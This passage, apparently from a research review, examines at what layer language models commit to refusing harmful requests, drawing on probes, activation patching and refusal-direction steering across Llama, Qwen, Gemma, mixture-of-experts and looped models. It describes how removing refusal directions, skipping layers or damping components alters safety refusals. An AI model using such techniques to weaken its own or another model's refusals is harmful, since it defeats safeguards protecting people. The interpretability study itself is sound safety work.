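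Interventions also differ in how long they last. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering at layer 21 made the model refuse every harmless request, but copying states from a refusing run one layer later restored almost no refusals. It seems unlikely that the outcome becomes fixed so completely between two neighboring layers. Armstrong and colleagues add their direction at every token position, including while the model writes. Liu and colleagues copied states only at the end of the prompt, then let the model continue without further intervention. If the model settles on its answer word by word, continued steering could make it refuse even where copying states once would not.

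Finally, the papers measure at different token positions. For Llama, Epifantsev and colleagues compared states with the refusal direction at the first template token after the request, and Reblitz-Richardson patched at the token just before the assistant's turn. Howard and colleagues placed their refusal probe at the last token of the prompt, where Weng and colleagues also measured. A peak at layer 11 at one position and at layer 24 at another could be the same information, measured at two stages of the model's processing.

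### How much disagreement is left

Most of the disagreement about Llama-3.1-8B disappears once each tool is matched to one meaning of "decide". Probes measure recognition of harmfulness, which is possible almost from the first layer. The lenses measure how strongly a state favors refusal words, which builds over the middle and later layers. Only patching comes close to measuring commitment, and it places the change between layers 14 and 16. The preference for refusal words apparently keeps growing for about nine layers after the point where removing the evidence of harm no longer changes the outcome. If so, the middle-layer view is right about when the outcome is fixed, and the two-stage view is right about when the refusal words appear.

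This reconciliation depends heavily on one patching study. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effect of patching on an internal refusal score, not on written answers, and the size of the effect varied between tests. At layer 12 it was -0.11 in the comparison across layers and -0.57 in a fuller test. The commitment at layer 16 was also one-directional, which is consistent with the steering results, where adding a direction at that layer still produced refusals. It is still unclear whether Llama stops responding to new evidence of harm before layer 24.

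The tools can't be reconciled in this way for Qwen2.5-7B, because Reblitz-Richardson tested commitment only at layer 21, where steering could still change the outcome. This suggests that the model hasn't yet decided just before "sorry" takes the lead, so deciding and wording may happen close together. But the steering was strong and continuous, and it may have overturned a decision that would have stood in a normal run.

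One experiment could settle most of the remaining questions. Researchers would use one set of matched harmful and harmless requests to find the part of the model's state that carries evidence of harm, and a separate set to run the test. In each test pair, they would replace that part with its counterpart from the other request, at every token position from a chosen layer onward, and keep replacing it while the model writes. They would repeat this for every starting layer, in both directions, and record whether the model's written answer is a refusal. They would also apply both lenses at the answer boundary in the unaltered runs.

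A patch should replace more than one direction in the model's activations. In Llama at layer 12, patching a single harm direction reproduced 59% of a full patch's effect on refusal, while patching a broader set of moral directions reproduced 85%. Replacing too little would leave some evidence of harm in place and make the model seem to decide at an earlier layer than it does.

For each request, this would give the layer after which the evidence no longer matters and the layer where refusal words begin to rank highest. If the evidence stops mattering well before refusal words rank highest, the late layers mostly express a decision the model has already made. If the two layers coincide, the late layers take part in the decision. If the layer where the evidence stops mattering varies widely between requests, an average depth for the model would mean little.

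A further check would be to run the same requests with an instruction to open every answer with a neutral sentence. The lens readings at the answer boundary should then change, as they did in the model that Yeo and colleagues trained to state the user's intent, but the depth at which the model actually decides whether to refuse should stay roughly the same.

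## Whether the depth stays the same as models grow

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, while the largest models in studies of refusal have 80. One simple guess is that an event at layer 16 of a small model happens at the same relative depth in a large one, so its layer number increases in proportion to the number of layers. Another is that it still happens at layer 16.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing evidence of harm stopped lowering the refusal score between layers 14 and 16. If relative depth stays the same as models grow, this change should happen between layers 36 and 41 of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. If the layer number stays the same, it should happen between layers 14 and 16 again, at a relative depth of about 0.2.

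The decision to refuse may stay at the same layer number as models grow, if recognizing harm takes a certain number of steps however many layers follow. It may instead stay at the same relative depth, if training spreads the same work over all the available layers. The answer could also be somewhere in between, because models don't use all their layers equally. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, found that models of different sizes underuse their depth, so extra layers don't necessarily stretch every stage of the computation by the same factor.

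### Steering at three depths in 11 models

Armstrong and colleagues made the widest comparison by size, running their three-depth steering test on 11 instruct models from five families. The table shows the highest refusal rate across five steering strengths, measured on 64 harmless prompts.

| Model | Layers | Quarter depth | Half depth | Three-quarter depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2% | 50% | 31% |
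| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 32 | 58% | 94% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 5% | 20% | 6% |

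The depths here are fractions of the number of layers, rounded down to a whole layer. In an 80-layer model, these are layers 20, 40 and 60, or relative depths of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.76.

Steering at half depth made 9 of the 11 models refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. One exception is Mistral-7B, which refused only 9% of harmful prompts without steering and may have little refusal behavior to trigger. The other is Qwen2.5-72B, which refused no prompts at layer 20 or 40, at any steering strength, but refused all of them at layer 60.

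Steering worked at layers 14 and 21 of Qwen2.5-7B but failed at layers 20 and 40 of Qwen2.5-72B. It should have worked at layer 20 if the layer number stayed the same as the model grew, and at layer 40 if the relative depth did. The later layers probably could not use the direction in the form it had at layer 40, as at layer 7 of the 7B model. The direction became usable between relative depths of 0.26 and 0.52 in the 7B model and between 0.51 and 0.76 in the 72B model, which is later in the larger model even as a share of its depth.

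The Llama models fit stable relative depth better. Steering at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B almost never worked, so a stable layer number predicts failure at layer 40 of Llama-3.1-70B, which is where steering worked best. Stable relative depth correctly predicts success there, but it doesn't predict the rest of the profile. The 8B model refused everything at quarter depth and almost nothing at three-quarter depth, while the 70B model responded about equally at both. (The difference between 38% and 41% is well within the noise for 64 prompts.)

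In Gemma-2, the effective layers move earlier as the models grow, whereas in Qwen2.5 they move later. Refusals at quarter depth rise with model size from 5% to 56% to 100%, while refusals at three-quarter depth fall from 100% to 63%. Quarter depth is layer 6, 10 and 11 respectively, so a direction that always becomes usable around layer 10 would produce this rise. This is the table's best evidence for a stable layer number, but it is a weak test because Gemma-2-27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma-2-9B and only four more layers.

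Two comparisons in the table help separate the effect of parameter count from that of layer count. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, and their results are nearly identical although one has more than four times as many parameters. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B have the same number of layers and nearly the same number of parameters, but steering works at different depths in the two models. Size alone therefore can't determine where steering works.

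Testing only three depths leaves gaps of 20 layers in the largest models, so a peak at layer 30 or 50 would go unnoticed. Armstrong and colleagues also ran the two largest models in 4-bit precision, which rounds the weights to save memory. Rounding can't fully explain the failure of Qwen2.5-72B at half depth, because Llama-3.1-70B responded there at the same precision, but it may affect the two models differently. They also detected refusals by matching phrases, which can miss unusual wording. This could affect the mid-range figures but is unlikely to turn 100% into 0%.

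### The layers chosen in 2024

The first evidence on size came from Arditi and colleagues, who picked one layer for each of 13 chat models. These models are older than those in the 2026 table, and the researchers searched mainly for the direction whose removal left the fewest refusals, not the one that best triggered refusals.

| Model | Chosen layer | Number of layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
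| Qwen 1.8B | 15 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 32 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 | 40 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 | 80 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 | 32 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 | 80 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 | 32 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Yi 34B | 37 | 60 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 | 18 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 28 | 0.52 |

Four of the families include a model with 32 layers and one with at least 60. The chosen layer in the smaller model gives a prediction for the larger one under each guess:

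| Larger model | Prediction from relative depth | Prediction from layer number | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 36 | 14 | 21 |
| Llama-3 70B | 31 | 12 | 25 |
| Qwen 72B | 43 | 17 | 62 |
| Yi 34B | 38 | 20 | 37 |

Relative depth gives a closer prediction than layer number for three of the four models. Its average error is about 10 layers, compared with about 20 for layer number. Ten layers is still a large error, and only the prediction for Yi 34B is accurate.

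The Qwen results agree with the 2026 results. In both generations, the effective layer is near the middle of the 7B model but at 0.76 of the depth or later in the 72B model. The search's cutoff may have hidden part of the shift in Qwen 72B.

In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested another search method on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, but their results can't resolve this because the search also excluded the later layers. The method selects a direction by its effect on internal states instead of refusal words. Adding the right direction should make the internal states for harmless prompts resemble those for harmful ones, and removing it should do the reverse.

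In the larger Qwen models, the chosen layer follows a third pattern and stays a similar distance from the output. It is 14, 16 and 17 layers before the last one in the 7B, 14B and 72B models, but only 8 in the 1.8B model. The pattern does not hold in Llama-3, where the distances are 19 and 54, so it may be a coincidence in Qwen.

The Llama results seem to conflict, because the 2024 search chose a layer 0.32 of the way through Llama-3 70B, but steering Llama-3.1-70B worked much better at half depth than at quarter depth. The search's selection rule probably explains most of this conflict. It required only that adding a direction raise the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts above 0. The Llama-3 70B direction barely passed with a score of 0.126 (a refusal probability of 53%), while the Llama-3 8B direction scored 7.681. A direction from layer 25 that barely triggers refusals fits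 well with the 38% refusal rate at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B.

A single chosen layer can be unreliable. In Llama-2, its relative depth goes from 0.45 to 0.67 to 0.27 as the models grow, which looks more like noise than a trend. The search used only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to choose among hundreds of candidates, so small differences between candidates could move the result by many layers.

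### A sweep of every layer in Llama-2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered every layer of the same three Llama-2 chat models. Their prompts paired a question, such as "Can you help me steal money?", with a refusal and a compliant answer. They computed a direction from the difference between the two answers and measured how much adding or subtracting it changed the model's probability of choosing the refusal.

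The effect peaked about 40% of the way through the layers, which would be around layers 13, 16 and 32 in the three models. This is some of the best evidence for stable relative depth, because it compares models from one family and covers every layer. However, the models only chose between two answers and never wrote a refusal, so the peak could partly reflect how a model processes multiple-choice questions.

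Ali and colleagues also found that steering had less effect in larger models. They summarize the decline with a curve, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the largest effect at any layer:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

This gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Almost all of the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three declining points, so the fit is little evidence about other sizes.

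They suggest that the additional layers in larger models weaken the effect of the added direction. Armstrong and colleagues' results don't show a general weakening with size. They measured the lowest strength at which each model refused half of the harmless prompts, as a multiple of the typical length of its residual stream vectors. In Gemma-2, this strength was 0.4 for the two smaller models and 0.1 for the 27B model. In the Llama models, it rose from 0.4 at 1B to 0.8 at 8B and was the same at 70B.

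### Steering that stops working in larger Qwen models

Liu and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice experiments on instructed refusals in Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have 48 and 64 layers. They first tested layers 16, 22 and 26, as they had in the 7B model, but these layers are proportionally much shallower in the larger models.

One test copied the state at the last token position from the answering run into the refusing run, then checked whether the model's next-token scores favored the correct letter over the wrong one. The table gives each layer's relative depth and whether the copy fully recovered the answer.

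| Model | Layer 16 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layers 40 to 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59, yes | 0.81, yes | 0.96, yes | no such layers |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.34, no | 0.47, no | 0.55, yes | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.25, no | 0.35, no | 0.41, no | 0.63 to 0.92, yes |

These results rule out a fixed layer number for this effect. Layer 16 was deep enough in the 7B model, but layer 22 was too early in the 14B model, as was layer 26 in the 32B model. All three results are consistent with a fixed relative depth somewhere between 0.47 and 0.55.

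But the test recovers an answer letter, so the change could mark the depth at which the model selects that letter rather than anything about refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, answer letters gain probability within a narrow range of layers even when no refusal is involved. A state copied from before that range would not yet encode a letter.

The steering result was more puzzling. Liu and colleagues averaged the differences between states in the refusing and answering runs to get a single direction. This direction captured 84% to 89% of the total difference in the 7B model, 72% to 81% in the 14B model and 88% to 91% in the 32B model. It would have captured little if each pair of runs had differed in its own way, so the geometry that makes steering look promising was still present in the larger models.

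But adding or removing the direction no longer changed what the larger models wrote. At standard strength, no run of the 14B model switched between answering and refusing. Half that strength, applied at layer 16, had been enough to stop the 7B model from answering.

The simplest explanation for why steering failed in the 32B model is that they steered too early. The three layers they steered were all at relative depths below 0.42, where copying whole states had also failed. They later found that copying worked at layers 40 to 58, but they did not report steering there. This explanation would also fit Qwen2.5-72B, which responded to steering at layer 60 but not at layer 40.

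The 14B model is harder to explain in this way. At layer 26, copying the state changed the scores for the two letters, but steering had no effect. Copying at that layer also did not change the written answer, so layer 26 may be just deep enough to affect the scores but too early to control the output. Liu and colleagues did not test the 21 layers after it, so their result shows that steering fails at the layers that worked in a smaller model but does not establish that it fails in larger models generally.

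### Whether refusal writing moves with size

Weng and colleagues' main figure for how late refusal is written doesn't show whether depth changes with model size. They report that 64% of the positive MLP contribution comes from the last quarter of the network, but this is a median over all the instruct models. Their 18 model pairs range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, so reporting the late share for each model should help show whether it varies with size.

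The layers they selected in individual models give a better comparison. The first set contains the layers where harm is easiest to detect from attention, and the second is usually the first sustained run of refusal-writing layers after that. Relative depths are in parentheses.

| Model | Layers | Harm most readable | Refusal writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 25 to 28 (0.53 to 0.60) | 32 to 35 (0.68 to 0.74) |
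| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 36 to 39 (0.61 to 0.66) | 50 to 52 (0.85 to 0.88) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18 to 21 (0.51 to 0.60) | 21 to 23 (0.60 to 0.66) |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 38 to 39 (0.97 to 1.00) | 39 (1.00) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 42 to 48 (0.67 to 0.76) | 47 to 53 (0.75 to 0.84) |

The two Gemma 4 models give the cleanest comparison. If relative depth were stable, refusal writing in the 31B model would start around layer 40. It starts at layer 50, later than either guess predicts. The gap between the two sets of layers also grows, from three layers to ten. The larger model may do more processing between recognizing harm and favoring refusal words, or its writing in those ten layers may be too weak or irregular to meet the selection rule.

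The Qwen3 models are not comparable, though they seem to offer even stronger evidence of a shift. In Qwen3-14B, harm was easiest to read in the last two layers, which left no later layers to search. Weng and colleagues so used a different rule for that model, choosing the run with the most refusal writing. Qwen3.8-27B also has late refusal writing, but it belongs to a newer generation, so size may not explain the difference.

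Models of similar size can differ more than the two Gemma 4 models do. With plain text instead of a chat template, six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had their largest MLP contribution at relative depths from 0.58 to 0.89. Gemma 3 12B was at 0.89 and Gemma 4 12B was at 0.62, a gap of 0.27. The start of refusal writing differed by only 0.17 between the two sizes of Gemma 4. These are different measures, but they suggest that a model's generation matters at least as much as its size. Weng and colleagues' results therefore don't establish a general shift with size, although one may exist within Gemma 4.

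### Beyond 72 billion parameters

The largest models in these studies are Qwen 72B and Qwen2.5-72B, with 80 layers each. Their results and those of the 70B Llama models suggest that relative depth is a better first guess than layer number, but the errors are large and Qwen fits neither. All the evidence at this size comes from steering and erasing directions. None of these studies tested whether an 80-layer model commits to refusing, so the depth of the commitment that Reblitz-Richardson found in Llama-3.1-8B could change with scale differently from the best steering layer.

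The Llama-3.1 family is well suited to testing this because Meta released it in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, with 32, 80 and 126 layers respectively. Researchers could locate the point of commitment in all three models, using the same prompts and full precision. If relative depth is stable, that point should be between layers 36 and 41 in the 70B model and between about 56 and 65 in the 405B model. If the layer number is stable, it should stay between 14 and 16 in both.

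Even a clear result from Llama would not settle the question for the leading commercial models, whose developers generally don't publish layer counts or give outsiders access to internal states. Extrapolating is risky even within a family, since nothing in the results for the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models suggested that the 72B model would fail to respond at half depth. Reliable evidence about a commercial model would have to come from testing that model. Its developer could do this fairly easily, because Armstrong and colleagues needed only 256 prompts to compute a direction and 64 more to test it at each depth.

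## Whether the depth stays the same across architectures and model families

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both have 80 layers, but steering at half depth made Llama refuse and had no effect on Qwen. Size can't explain that, so the cause is probably another difference between the two families, such as their training. Several studies from 2026 compare refusal across families, and some include models whose architecture has no clear counterpart to "layer 16".

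### Four families at the same relative depth

Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with the main test layer at a relative depth of 0.52 in each. If every family committed to refusing at the same relative depth, either all four models should have committed by this layer or none should have.

The measurements come from a template token at the end of the prompt, just before the model's turn. The internal states at this token differ from prompt to prompt in surprisingly few ways. Reblitz-Richardson counts those ways with the participation ratio, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the states along their $i$-th principal axis:

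$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the states varied equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, the ratio would be 10. The ratio was between 8 and 15 in all four models, although each state has thousands of dimensions. At ordinary text positions in the same layers, it was mostly above 30.

Any information about a request that these models pass on at this position, including whether to refuse it, therefore goes through a narrow channel. The channel may be narrow because of how template tokens work more than because of refusal, since these tokens get all their information about a request through attention. We also can't use the narrowness to infer at what depth a model decides, because Reblitz-Richardson measured it at only one layer per model.

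The patching results are more informative about depth. Here "effect" means the change in an internal refusal score when harmless content replaces harmful content:

| Model | Layers | Layer tested | Effective dimensions | Effect of removing evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 16 | 14.7 | -0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 14 | 8.6 | -2.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 | 10.2 | -0.014 |
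| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 12 | 12.8 | not tested |

Removing the evidence at the same relative depth still lowered the score in OLMo and Qwen but had no measurable effect in Llama. Llama's decision is therefore fixed before layer 16, while OLMo's is fixed at that layer or later, if at all.

Even the clear Llama effects are small (-0.12 at layer 8, -0.11 at layer 12 and -0.20 at layer 14). The 95% interval at layer 16 runs from -0.084 to 0.052, which doesn't rule out an effect three-quarters as large as the one at layer 12.

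The scores also have different units in different models, so -2.70 in Qwen doesn't mean a stronger effect than -0.62 in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson gets around this with a ratio that compares adding evidence of harm with removing it:

$$A = \frac{|E_{\text{add}}| - |E_{\text{remove}}|}{|E_{\text{add}}| + |E_{\text{remove}}|}$$

A ratio near 1 means only adding evidence matters, and a ratio near -1 means only removing it does. In Llama at layer 16, adding evidence changed the score by 0.142, which gives a ratio of $A = 0.128/0.156 = 0.82$, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.98. At layer 12 the ratio was -0.28, with an interval from -0.47 to 0.03. The intervals don't overlap, so something in Llama seems to change between these layers, but the raw effects are too small to place the change precisely. Qwen's ratio at its test layer was -0.60.

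GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Reblitz-Richardson tested it by changing that reasoning instead of its internal state. With an inserted argument that a harmless request would cause harm, the model refused all seven requests tested. With an inserted argument that a harmful request was acceptable, it complied with six of ten, and with five of the same ten in a repeat. In the cases where the insertion changed the outcome, that outcome had not been fixed at any layer by the end of the prompt. The samples are tiny, and an inserted argument may overturn decisions that the model's own reasoning would not have changed.

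The layer with the most effective refusal direction also varied between families, from layer 19 in OLMo to 14 in Qwen and 13 in Llama, at relative depths of 0.61, 0.52 and 0.42. OLMo and Llama have the same number of layers and almost the same number of parameters, yet their most effective layers are six apart, so neither a fixed layer number nor a fixed relative depth fits both models.

OLMo and Llama look more alike in which components produce the refusal signal. By the layer tested, MLPs had supplied 38% of the push along the refusal direction in OLMo and 30% in Llama, and most of the push came from attention. Weng and colleagues attributed nearly all of the refusal signal in Llama to the MLPs, but they counted the whole network and measured contributions to refusal words. Both results could be right if attention assembles the signal in the first half of the network and the MLPs turn it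 into words in the second half.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* studies Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It has 19 layers, and in all but the first, the router picks six of 128 experts. The model refuses harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages than in English, and the researchers wanted to know whether it fails to recognize the harm in those languages.

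The depth at which models decide to refuse differs across architectures and model families. A probe could identify which of six languages a prompt was in with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for random guessing. The middle of the network therefore represents requests in a way that depends relatively little on language. Harm directions computed separately for each language were also nearly the same at layer 11 (relative depth 0.61), with cosine similarities of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between Indian languages and English.

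The researchers then added the harm direction at different layers, for harmful requests that the model had answered, and counted how many it now refused:

| Layer | Relative depth | Requests now refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.44 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.67 | 47% |
| 14 | 0.78 | 29% |

In a separate test at layer 10, the same strength recovered 65% of refusals and made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same length recovered about 13%.

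The researchers read the drop after layer 10 as a sign that the model decides whether to refuse around layers 11 and 12. That would be proportionally deeper than in Llama-3.1-8B, though at a lower layer number. Part of the drop may instead come from using the same strength setting at every layer. Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth, so the same setting may have had less effect in the later layers.

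The change in the model's states that accompanies refusal keeps growing past the depth where steering loses its effect. The average difference between states in refusing and complying runs had a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. These lengths somewhat exaggerate the trend, because the last layer's vectors are unusually long in general.

#### A refusal that takes shape during generation

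Adding the harm direction once had little lasting effect. When it was added at layer 10, the logit lens showed that the log-probability of refusal words was 1.70 higher at that layer and 0.62 higher at layer 14, but 1.31 lower at the output, than without the addition. The 65% recovery came from adding the direction at every generation step. The researchers conclude that Sarvam-30B builds up its refusal over the course of generation rather than deriving it from the harm signal in a single pass.

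The single-pass evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Even without steering, refusal words had a log-probability of about -38 at the output, so the model was extremely unlikely to write one at that point. A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning first, so a lens that measures words like "sorry" would miss an early decision to refuse that the model had not yet expressed. A better test would add the direction only while the model processes the prompt and then check the finished answer.

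#### A writer and an opposer

To find which components produce the late change, the researchers estimated how much each one contributes to the logit of a refusal word. If $c$ is the vector that a component adds and $z$ is that logit, the estimate is

$$\text{attribution}(c) = c \cdot \nabla_c z$$

The gradient $\nabla_c z$ is the rate at which the logit $z$ changes as the addition $c$ changes, so multiplying it by $c$ approximates the addition's total effect on the logit. In the last layer, the expert block scored +9.5 and attention scored -8.9, while everything in the earlier layers scored close to zero. The study calls the expert block a writer and attention an opposer.

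The two scores almost cancel, so a modest change to either might tip the outcome. The researchers tried several changes and measured the cost in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text:

| Change | Answered harmful requests that became refusals | Perplexity relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the last layer's attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
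| Double the last expert block's output | 50% (of 6 requests) | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of its shared expert, which processes every token | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit or disable a few attention heads | 0% to 3% | 0.94 to 1.01 |

With attention halved, the model also refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Doubling the writer damaged the text, and the few answers that changed were not clean refusals. Based on the attribution scores alone, it should have worked about twice as well as halving the opposer, since it would add 9.5 to the logit instead of 4.45. But attribution scores describe small changes around the model's normal state, so they can be a poor guide to a change as large as doubling a component.

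Halving the opposer, a component in layer 18, can turn an answer into a refusal. This complicates the claim that Sarvam-30B commits around layer 12, because the outcome can still be changed at the last layer. But like the layer-skipping results in *SafeDepth*, it shows that the model still depends on its late layers, not that it still responds to evidence of harm.

The experts that respond to harm also differ more between languages toward the end of the network. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts whose use correlated most with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. At layer 18, at most two were, about as many as chance would give. Refusals in Hindi and English may therefore form in the same late layers but through mostly different experts. This could explain why the model recognizes harm in every language but refuses unevenly.

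#### What recurs in a second model

The researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The harm-related experts again overlapped most in the middle layers and hardly at all at the output. Qwen3 also had a late writer, with a score of +10.2 at layer 47, and an opposer, with a score of -10.2 at layer 40. The writer is in the last layer of both models, but the opposer is at a relative depth of 0.85 in Qwen3, compared with 1.00 in the first model.

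Damping the opposer in Qwen3-30B-A3B did not change perplexity. Amplifying the writers across a band of layers raised the refusal rate by 24 percentage points to 59%, but stronger amplification degraded the text. The researchers suspect that Sarvam-30B responds more cleanly because its shared expert is always active. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B without a reasoning phase, so its results can't confirm that refusal forms during generation.

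### Models whose depth is a runtime setting

Recurrent-depth models, whose operator chooses how many passes to run, apply the same block $f$ repeatedly to the internal state $h$, with the input $x$ available each time:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

After the last pass, or loop, an output layer predicts the next token. Azizi and colleagues tested several Ouro models, which run their whole stack of layers in each loop and use four loops at full depth. They measured each model's refusal gap, which is its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its rate on harmless ones. The gap is 0 if a model refuses everything or nothing.

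| Model | Harm probe AUC after 1 loop | After 4 loops | Refusal gap after 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

After one loop, harm is almost fully readable in all three models, but the refusal gap is only 16% to 56% of its final size. After two loops, the gap reaches 96% of its final size in the larger model, and 77% and 78% in the smaller ones.

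Broken text could distort these figures, so Azizi and colleagues dropped answers with too much repetition. After one loop, this filter kept only 98 of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's 260 answers to harmful requests, compared with 96% of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's, so the larger model's drop from 0.83 to 0.46 is the more trustworthy result.

They also compared the probabilities that each model gave to a fixed compliant sentence and a fixed refusal, without generating text. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the compliant sentence the higher probability for 41% of harmful requests at full depth and 77% after one loop. The share for harmless requests barely changed. Ouro-1.4B showed a similar harm-specific shift, but Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed none, so the two kinds of evidence conflict for the larger model.

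#### Why the early state does not lead to refusal

The early state seems to hold the harm signal in a form that the output layer can't fully use. Azizi and colleagues computed a refusal direction after each loop and compared it with the one at full depth. After one loop, the cosine similarity was 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. They suggest that the earlier this direction settles, the better refusal holds up when the model runs fewer loops. The larger model fits this pattern, but the two smaller ones don't, because Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has a higher similarity than Ouro-1.4B and still loses more of its refusal gap.

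Adding the full-depth direction after one loop gave mixed support. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91% and refusals of harmless requests from 49% to 69%. In the other two models, it raised both rates by similar amounts, so they refused more often but not much more selectively.

The number of loops needed also varies between requests. In a hypothetical test on Ouro-1.4B, Azizi and colleagues picked the smallest number of loops that gave the right outcome for each prompt. The refusal gap was 0.90, larger than the model achieves at full depth, with an average of 1.5 loops. Choosing the depth in hindsight inflates this gap, because it also counts lucky successes. But using one depth for all harmful requests and another for all harmless ones gave little of the benefit, so the depth a request needs seems to depend on more than whether it is harmful.

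#### Removing layers from an ordinary model

To check whether less computation weakens refusal in any model, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary 28-layer model. With two layers removed, it kept 63% of its accuracy on grade-school math problems and 89% of its refusal gap. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a recurrent model, kept 40% of its math accuracy and 16% of its refusal gap when stopped after one loop. Of the two, only the recurrent model lost a larger share of its refusal gap than of its math accuracy.

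The comparison is rough. With two layers removed, only 35% of the ordinary model's answers passed the repetition filter, and removing a quarter of the layers reduced its math accuracy to nearly zero. With a single layer removed, the difference between refusal and math ability was within the noise. Among the recurrent models, only Ouro-1.4B-Thinking clearly lost refusal faster than math ability.

In Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests still became detectable before the refusal direction settled. A quarter of the way through the network, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.88, but the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.04 to the final one. Three-quarters of the way through, the similarity was 0.53. The directions settle much faster in Ouro, perhaps because every loop uses the same weights and so has to read and write the state in a compatible form.

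*SafeDepth* tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skips some layers in the second half of the network to save computation. This version gave harmful answers to half of a set of difficult requests. Restoring one layer at a relative depth of 0.55 or 0.61 while the model processed the prompt lowered this rate to 21.9%. Restoring a layer at 0.71 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring the last layer had no effect.

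Restoring all the skipped layers helped much more during the prompt than during the answer. In a larger comparison, restoring them during the prompt cut the rate of harmful answers from 41.7% to 9.6%, while restoring them during the answer cut it only to 36.4%. Some of the larger drop came from a general increase in refusing, because refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 12.0% to 27.6%. Still, most of the computation that matters for refusal in this model seems to take place before it writes anything, which differs from the account of Sarvam-30B.

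#### A model with 32 loops, and training at random depths

Huginn-0125 has a fixed entry section, a middle block that loops, and a fixed exit section. Its developers trained it with an average of 32 loops. The released model refuses poorly, so Azizi and colleagues gave it safety training in two ways. The standard method corrects the model's output only after the last loop, while the other corrects it at a loop picked at random for each training example.

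| Loops | Refusal gap, last-loop training | Refusal gap, random-loop training | Harmful help, last-loop training | Harmful help, random-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.19 | 0.00 | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | -0.05 | 0.12 | 43% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 19% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 4% | 3% |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 3% | 2% |
| 32 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 3% | 2% |

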